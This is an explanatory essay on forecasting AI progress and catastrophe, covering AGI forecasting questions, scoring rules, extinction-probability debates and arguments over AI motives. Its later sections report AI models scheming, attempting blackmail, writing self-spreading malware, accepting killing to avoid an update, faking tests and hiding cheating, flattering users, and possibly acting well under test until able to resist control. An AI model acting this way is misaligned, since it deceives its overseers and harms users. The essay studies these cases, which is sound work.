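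Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, looked for tests that a panel of simulated experts should pass before anyone trusts it. They had panels of language models predict AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the true scores were available. The two leading models they tested were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions on two of the benchmarks became useless, which suggests that the panels had been using that information and not just guessing from the pattern of numbers.

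These tests can show that a panel is untrustworthy, but not that it is right about crime, because predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting how many gangs will take up ransomware. The panels were also overconfident. Depending on the benchmark, their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

### Asking experts directly

Some critics would skip the breakdown and ask security experts directly how much damage a new model will cause in a year, after describing the model to them in detail, including everything it did in testing. Experts can consider that a profitable attack will attract imitators, that companies will spend more on defence once losses mount, and that a government might step in. The four-factor formula leaves all of this out unless somebody adds it. Critics also suspect that experts who agree on a dozen narrow questions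 may disagree about how to combine the answers, and that this disagreement is hidden when the modeller chooses the method.

Murray and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a detailed breakdown inevitably misses some routes to harm that an expert would have considered when giving an overall figure. They reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that a breakdown shows where people differ. Suppose two experts both expect $144 million of damage, but one thinks AI will mostly bring in new gangs and the other thinks it will mostly make existing gangs more successful. They would recommend different defences, but nobody could see this disagreement from their totals alone.

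Asking experts directly for estimates has not had encouraging results either. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the participants' original estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions of the laboratory trial's results. The experts in the epidemic survey were wrong by years about when AI would match virologists. This doesn't show that a four-factor model would have done better, since its inputs also come from experts.

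For now, a detailed model is easier to justify for choosing between defences than for estimating total harm. Anyone who needs the total should probably estimate it both directly and with the model, and treat a large gap as a sign that one method has left something out. Ransomware against small companies would be a good test case, because it happens often enough to produce new figures every year. One group of experts could predict next year's losses directly while another estimated the model's four factors, and a few years of results would begin to show which group came closer.

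## Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

Most of the numbers in a risk model, and most predicted dates for AGI, come from experts. The usual way to find out whose numbers to trust is to write forecasts down and score them later. To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether the event happened.

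The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a *State of AI Report* every autumn with predictions for the next twelve months, and grades them a year later. Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how Benaich marked last year's ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. When a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them. But the last of his October 2026 predictions is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Under a loose definition, AGI had already arrived when he made the prediction. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying in September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

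Once a question resolves, a scoring rule measures how accurate the forecast was. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so someone who gave 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Under either rule, a single forecast is weak evidence of skill, because 80% forecasts ought to fail a fifth of the time.

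### Resolution criteria for AGI

Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Anthony (2020) wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To count, a single system has to do four things, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
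- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the other three results to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the criteria require one system to achieve all four. The Turing test result is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. GPT-4.5's best-known pass came in five-minute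 chats that were mostly small talk.

A company that tried to meet all four criteria might well succeed with today's models. But companies generally train their products not to pose as people, and few customers will pay for skill at an old video game. The question could therefore stay open even after models have the abilities it was meant to track.

In October 2025, the median forecast for this question was 17 October 2027. It moved to 23 June 2028 on Metaculus at one point in 2026, then moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, later that year.

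The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio as well as text, according to a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari, so a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot wouldn't count. The Metaculus median for this question moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to 8 November 2030 in the second half of 2026.

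A forecasting question can have exact criteria and still not measure what it is meant to measure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a third Metaculus question, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the criteria were graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought exam results couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers.

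#### Asking Nick Bostrom

A forecasting question about AGI can be settled by a judge instead of a list of tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included a question on whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. A judge can weigh everything a system does and can ignore a missing Atari score, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinions as well as the technology. One version of the question runs to 2100, and Bostrom, who was born in 1973, probably won't live long enough to settle it.

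Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the answers with those from a survey of participants after the tournament. That survey used two other definitions.

| What has to happen | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as deeply | 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

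Both groups thought Bostrom was more likely to declare AGI by 2050 than human labour was to be fully replaced by 2070, even though the second deadline is twenty years later. Some of the difference may arise because more people took the survey than answered the Bostrom question, and because the survey didn't reward accuracy. But a gap this large suggests that many participants expected Bostrom to declare AGI well before it transformed the economy.

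### How definitions move the dates

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis have both forecast when AGI will arrive. In October 2026, Hassabis said he expected it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, so he seems to expect AGI sooner than Hassabis does.

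Legg, however, uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder, he reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, that gap would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's forecast range ends in late 2029. So unless Legg has shortened the gap, he expects such a system later than Hassabis does.

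Legg and Hassabis have each proposed a test of machine intelligence. Legg would give a system all the typical human cognitive tasks, then let teams of people search for weaknesses for months with full access to its workings. If they found none, it would pass. Finding no weaknesses wouldn't prove there are none, but the time limit ensures a verdict. Hassabis would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915. The outcome would be clear, but almost no human could pass, and success would be evidence of ability in physics more than of the full range of cognitive abilities.

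A forecast window that starts on the day someone speaks can also escape scoring, because a person who says "within three years" every year keeps moving the deadline. Hassabis's window has at least narrowed. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he said three to five years in June, which meant mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years in October, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

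The most careful definition of AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

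The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Their estimate would reach 50% around 2057, if we interpolate between the median expert's dates.

Some of the panel's other forecasts soon looked cautious. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced one of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert in a 2025 survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was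 proved in November. A 60% chance spread over fifteen years at a constant rate is only about 6% in any one year, though the proof doesn't refute the forecast.

#### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

In LEAP's first survey, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid one, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finish years of research in days or weeks. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

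Critics objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which might have led participants to treat it as a minimum. One of the researchers replied that participants had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute did agree to add the words "best matching" to its results.

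A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, sets out the other objection, which was that the figures weren't probabilities. Participants had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that none will. You might answer 100%, because that is the most likely vote, or 60%, because that is the average. Someone who was certain that the panel would split 60 to 40 would also answer 60%, so nobody can recover the probabilities from such answers.

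The institute accepted this too and changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake is easy to make, and it would have been much harder to find if the institute hadn't published the exact wording of its questions.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For four months they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

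| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are closer to one observation than to four, because they all came from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would suggest that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

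The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may simply expect technologies in their own field to improve quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

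The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Only 38 questions had resolved, just a few of them about AI, so the tournament might have missed a modest relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has made his announcement by the first deadline. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the AI experts at 9%.

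*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In a 2023 follow-up, sceptical and worried forecasters worked together to find the source of their disagreement, but they still didn't agree.

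Even perfect forecasts of test scores wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores for 2025. But someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still expect AGI to take decades, because they doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI thinks this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later.

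### The argument over extinction probabilities

In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on numbers like these, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only three ways to provide one.

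*Induction* starts from past cases. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always requires some judgement, and the estimate gets worse as the cases become less similar. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

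*Deduction* starts from a model of how the world works. Asteroids are the best example of an extinction risk that can be estimated this way. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. These estimates rest on much shakier assumptions, and even a correct one would not show whether people could control AGI.

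The remaining forecasts rest on subjective judgement, so readers have to trust the forecasters' numbers without a method to support them. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. How the question is asked can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

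Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later at Metaculus, replied that people who reject the numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", which readers could take to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Hickman also thinks changes in a forecast are useful. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers contradicted one another, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February.

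Numbers also let readers find inconsistencies that would be undetectable in phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried", as one of Hickman's own examples unintentionally shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000.

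The Ukraine example is less helpful for judging forecasts of extinction, because wars have many precedents and the question resolved within three months. Hickman makes a good case for stating probabilities, but it doesn't follow that they are accurate enough to justify a costly law.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and probably increase the risk, as the essay also claims. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. By the same reasoning, we should check that those policies are adequate if the risk is high. They reply in advance that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who has to make the argument,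 but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

### The arithmetic of rare events

A good track record might make up for the lack of a method, but a track record on rare events takes a very long time to build. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a series of disasters and another gives 0.1%. Each time no disaster happens, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If we start with even odds, the number of uneventful trials, n, that brings them to 20 to 1 satisfies:

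(0.999/0.99)<sup>n</sup> = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

If each trial is a year, this takes until the 2350s. A single disaster would shift the odds tenfold toward the higher forecast and cancel most of the evidence gathered by then for the lower one.

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can be tested only once. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of about 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would end the century 50.7% confident in the lower one.

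Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point by imagining two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1%, so G exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. So many are needed because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and luck on the other ninety-nine hides the difference.

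This setup makes the problem look harder than it has to be. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores on the ordinary ones are identical and the luck cancels out. By my<br>

 calculation, the logarithmic score would then separate them after roughly 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot of rare events to wait for, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to extinction.

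Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite if the event occurs, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the high end of the range. But a high estimate can also be honest. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should report the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure.

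### Disasters that leave no record

Observer selection is the bias that occurs because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 10% chance of extinction per century and 1,000 safe planets each have a 0.1% chance, people will survive ten centuries on about 349 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones. All the survivors will have a history without an extinction, including those on the dangerous planets, who were lucky.

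People disagree about how much the survivors can learn from this. If they reason as though they were picked at random from all the surviving planets, they should think there is a 74% chance that their planet is safe. On a stricter view, they learn nothing, because anyone alive to check the record would find no such catastrophe in it. On either view, smaller disasters are better evidence because they leave people alive to count them.

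Observer selection also distorts forecasters' incentives. Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the forecast in the second half of 2026 was 1%. A participant who cared only about points should answer as close to 0% as the site allows, because if humans are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. The infinite penalty that worries Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore never apply to extinction itself, and forecasters have an incentive to give estimates that are too low.

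A forecast can help prevent the disaster it warns about and then score worse because the disaster didn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that attackers will use a certain flaw to shut down a power grid within a year. The grid's operators read the forecast and repair the flaw, and no shutdown occurs. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09, and a rival who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0, even though the first forecast was far more useful.

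Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared this with asteroids. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, but it is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

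Conditional forecasts help with this. The epidemic-risk survey, for example, asked for one estimate of the risk with safeguards and another without them. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other estimate.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes four quarterly tournaments in which Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI bots by a large margin each time. It also explains why many earlier claims of human-level forecasting were doubtful. Most came from backtesting, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened, and researchers had not reliably reproduced those results on questions about the future.

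As of May 2026, professional forecasters still beat individual bots, though the bots were improving steadily. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a team of professionals and a team of the best bots received almost the same score.

This comparison covers only questions that resolved within months. A bot can answer thousands of them, so it can build a track record much faster than a person can. But a track record on rare events still builds slowly, because few of them happen and a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with views on extinction. There is no evidence yet that the relationship is any stronger for machines, so a bot's skill at forecasting elections, even if it matches a professional's, is not a reason to place special trust in its probability of human extinction.

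## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be refuted

Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss the idea both rely mostly on arguments. Researchers can test some steps in these arguments long before the outcome is known.

### Splitting the argument into premises

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises:

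1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

"Destroy" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI running the government while people otherwise live as they like. The period considered is a few thousand years.

If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories. The table sorts these stories by how testable they are, which Cappelen and colleagues don't do.

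| Survival story | What people could observe in advance | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | Whether new models keep improving | Whether progress would resume after a stall |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans more powerful AI | Whether governments pass a ban and enforce it | Whether the ban would last |
| Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy us | How existing models behave | Whether far more powerful models would behave the same way |
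| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | How often monitors catch misbehaviour in trials | Whether they would catch a system much more capable than they are |

The first premise is easier to test because it is about capability. Some people expect progress to stall because they think larger language models won't learn to plan, or because developers will run out of human text to train them on. Models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, which counts against both ideas as predictions about the 2020s. Progress could still stall later, and a stall could end after a decade or a century.

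Oversight is the hardest story to test, because it has to work for so long. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate. An annual risk of 0.1% would leave humanity only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. This assumes the risk never falls. If it halved every century, the chance would be about 82%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to fluctuate as new capabilities get ahead of old safeguards. Experience alone can't show which pattern is right, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to establish that the annual risk is below 0.1%.

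Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance of success gets 6.25%. At 10% each the result is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. The inputs are as hard to justify as other probabilities of extinction, but the calculation shows how testing a premise can change the estimate. If evidence ruled out a technical plateau, the 6.25% estimate would double to 12.5%, though the prediction would still be neither proved nor refuted.

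### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for existential risk from AI fails even before the evidence is considered. As they state it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have making paperclips as its only goal, and kill everyone to get more metal.

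Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use different senses of "intelligence". In the first, superintelligence means having more of the intelligence humans have, which would include the ability to think about ethics. They call this general intelligence. In the second, intelligence is only skill at achieving a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence.

Müller and Cannon argue that neither general nor instrumental intelligence works in both premises. An AI with general intelligence could ask whether paperclips are worth killing for, and change its goal, as people sometimes do. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might resemble today's chess programs, which play very well but have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve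 its chances. They ask why a program that can reason about so much outside the game couldn't also realise that some things matter more than Go.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could understand everything people say about ethics without caring about it. It could judge another goal only by its current goal of winning at Go, and caring about people would usually not help it win more games.

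There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and its paperclips unless the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström also allows that Müller and Cannon could be right if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three of these claims. Even if they are true, people might not be safe, because it might be morally right to replace them with beings that feel more pleasure.

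Häggström fixes the logic by replying that an AI could be good enough at planning to escape human control without questioning its final goal. But he assumes that the AI has a stable final goal, and he concedes that this makes part of the reasoning circular. It is not obvious that a language model has one. The orthogonality thesis is also limited to the claim that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. How likely companies are to build one depends on what training does to a model's motives.

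### The charge of unfalsifiability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think companies are very likely to build a superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can train a model to behave well but can't choose the motives that produce the behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to have children and produced people who invented birth control. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue strange goals, and that everyone would die as a side effect.

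Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes motives should predict something about the models that companies train today, though they don't demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. If the theory predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

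Barnett and colleagues also think that current models count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This argument doesn't fit well with the first complaint, because current models can be evidence against a theory only if it predicts something about them. The two complaints are compatible if Yudkowsky and Soares change the theory's predictions after each result. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of doing so, saying that the two failed to foresee how easily developers could make language models friendly, then maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

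Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train a model to sound friendly whatever its motives are. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page on the book's website, describes a chatbot's good behaviour as the current balance of many forces inside it, a balance that might be different in a superintelligence.

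Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because we trust the coworker partly from knowing a great deal about people and cookies. We know less about AI systems, and developers spend months training them to seem helpful.

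### Six kinds of behaviour

If a well-meaning model and a strange one would behave alike in ordinary use, the place to look is in unusual situations. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they think support their theory:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes. In the released version, such extreme actions were rare.
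- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing to kill a person, or acted as if they were, to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- xAI's Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
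- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, psychosis and suicidal behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They add that these behaviours are rare, and that developers have made models much easier to control by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them.

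In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter, S.K., gives stranger examples, such as an older ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals. S.K. also points out that Grok called itself MechaHitler after reportedly being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Few people would respond to that instruction in this way. On the other side, the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they probably acquire many human concepts, including honesty and helpfulness, early in training.

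This dispute is hard to settle because neither side has said what would make a motive alien. A model might blackmail someone because it has read about people doing it, or because blackmail would serve a goal that no person has. Researchers could test the first explanation by training a model on text with the stories of blackmail removed. If the model still worked out that it could threaten an engineer, imitation would be a less likely explanation. One experiment wouldn't be conclusive, because removing every such story would be difficult and a model might work out the idea from other texts.

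Whether AI motives resemble human ones may also matter less than both sides suggest. S.K. observes that if AI systems have human drives, making them safe could be as hard as preventing people from supporting the Nazis. Alien motives, however, could be harmless in a system that reliably follows instructions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for reliable instruction-following because it leaves more room for error than giving an AI long-term goals to pursue as hard as it can.

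One item on the list bears on Müller and Cannon's argument. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, chatbots will say that it is wrong to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. Current models, at least, can have moral knowledge without acting on it.

#### When good behaviour has to count

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six observations in favour of their theory, and so accept that it predicts something about existing models. They must then accept that different observations would have counted against it.

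Suppose you think the theory that predicts AI catastrophe and the theory that AI is easy to make nice are equally likely. You think the chance of seeing blackmail in a certain test is 90% if the first theory is right and 60% if the second is. Seeing blackmail should raise your confidence in the first theory from 50% to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Not seeing it should lower your confidence to 20%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. You can't consistently count blackmail as evidence for the theory and ignore its absence.

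The charge that the theory implies nothing about earlier systems is therefore too strong. A fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares assembled the list after the events, so readers can't tell how many other results they would have accepted as support. They could answer this complaint by publishing predictions, with probabilities, about the next generation of models.

Barnett and colleagues could do the same. If correcting problems as they appear makes models safe in general, newer models should also misbehave less in kinds of situations they weren't trained on. If it only hides the problems, misbehaviour should become rarer in familiar tests but remain common in new ones. An outside group could write new scenarios each year, keep them secret until the test, and compare how often models misbehave in the new scenarios and in familiar tests.

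#### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such tests to stop helping when they are most needed, once AI is able to kill everyone. Until then, developers can learn from mistakes, but afterward their methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between the two periods. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to also spend some time between being powerless and unstoppable.

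If they are right, there should be a period when AI systems sometimes resist control but fail. Developers could then see whether methods that worked on weaker systems still work on stronger ones. S.K. answers that a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it was strong enough to resist control successfully. If so, good behaviour in tests would be little evidence of safety, and researchers would need other evidence, for example from examining what goes on inside the model.

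### Why an untestable claim might still deserve belief

Defenders of the argument for catastrophe also have more general replies to the charge of unfalsifiability, the simplest being that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. The number of fish in the sea at noon on 1 January 1500 was either odd or even, though we will never know which. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, concludes that such futures can't be proved or disproved, and that we can judge only how plausible they are.

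This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify much confidence. Nobody should be 95% sure that the number of fish was even. The reply applies equally to the claim that a superintelligence would be safe.

#### Predicting the end without the path

Another reply is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps. If you play chess against the best chess program, you can't predict its moves, but you can be almost certain that it will win. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Similarly, one might be unable to say what AI will do next year and still be confident about where its development will end.

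These examples are convincing because each has a long record behind it. The chess program has beaten people in thousands of games, and physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms. There is no comparable record of civilisations that built a superintelligence.

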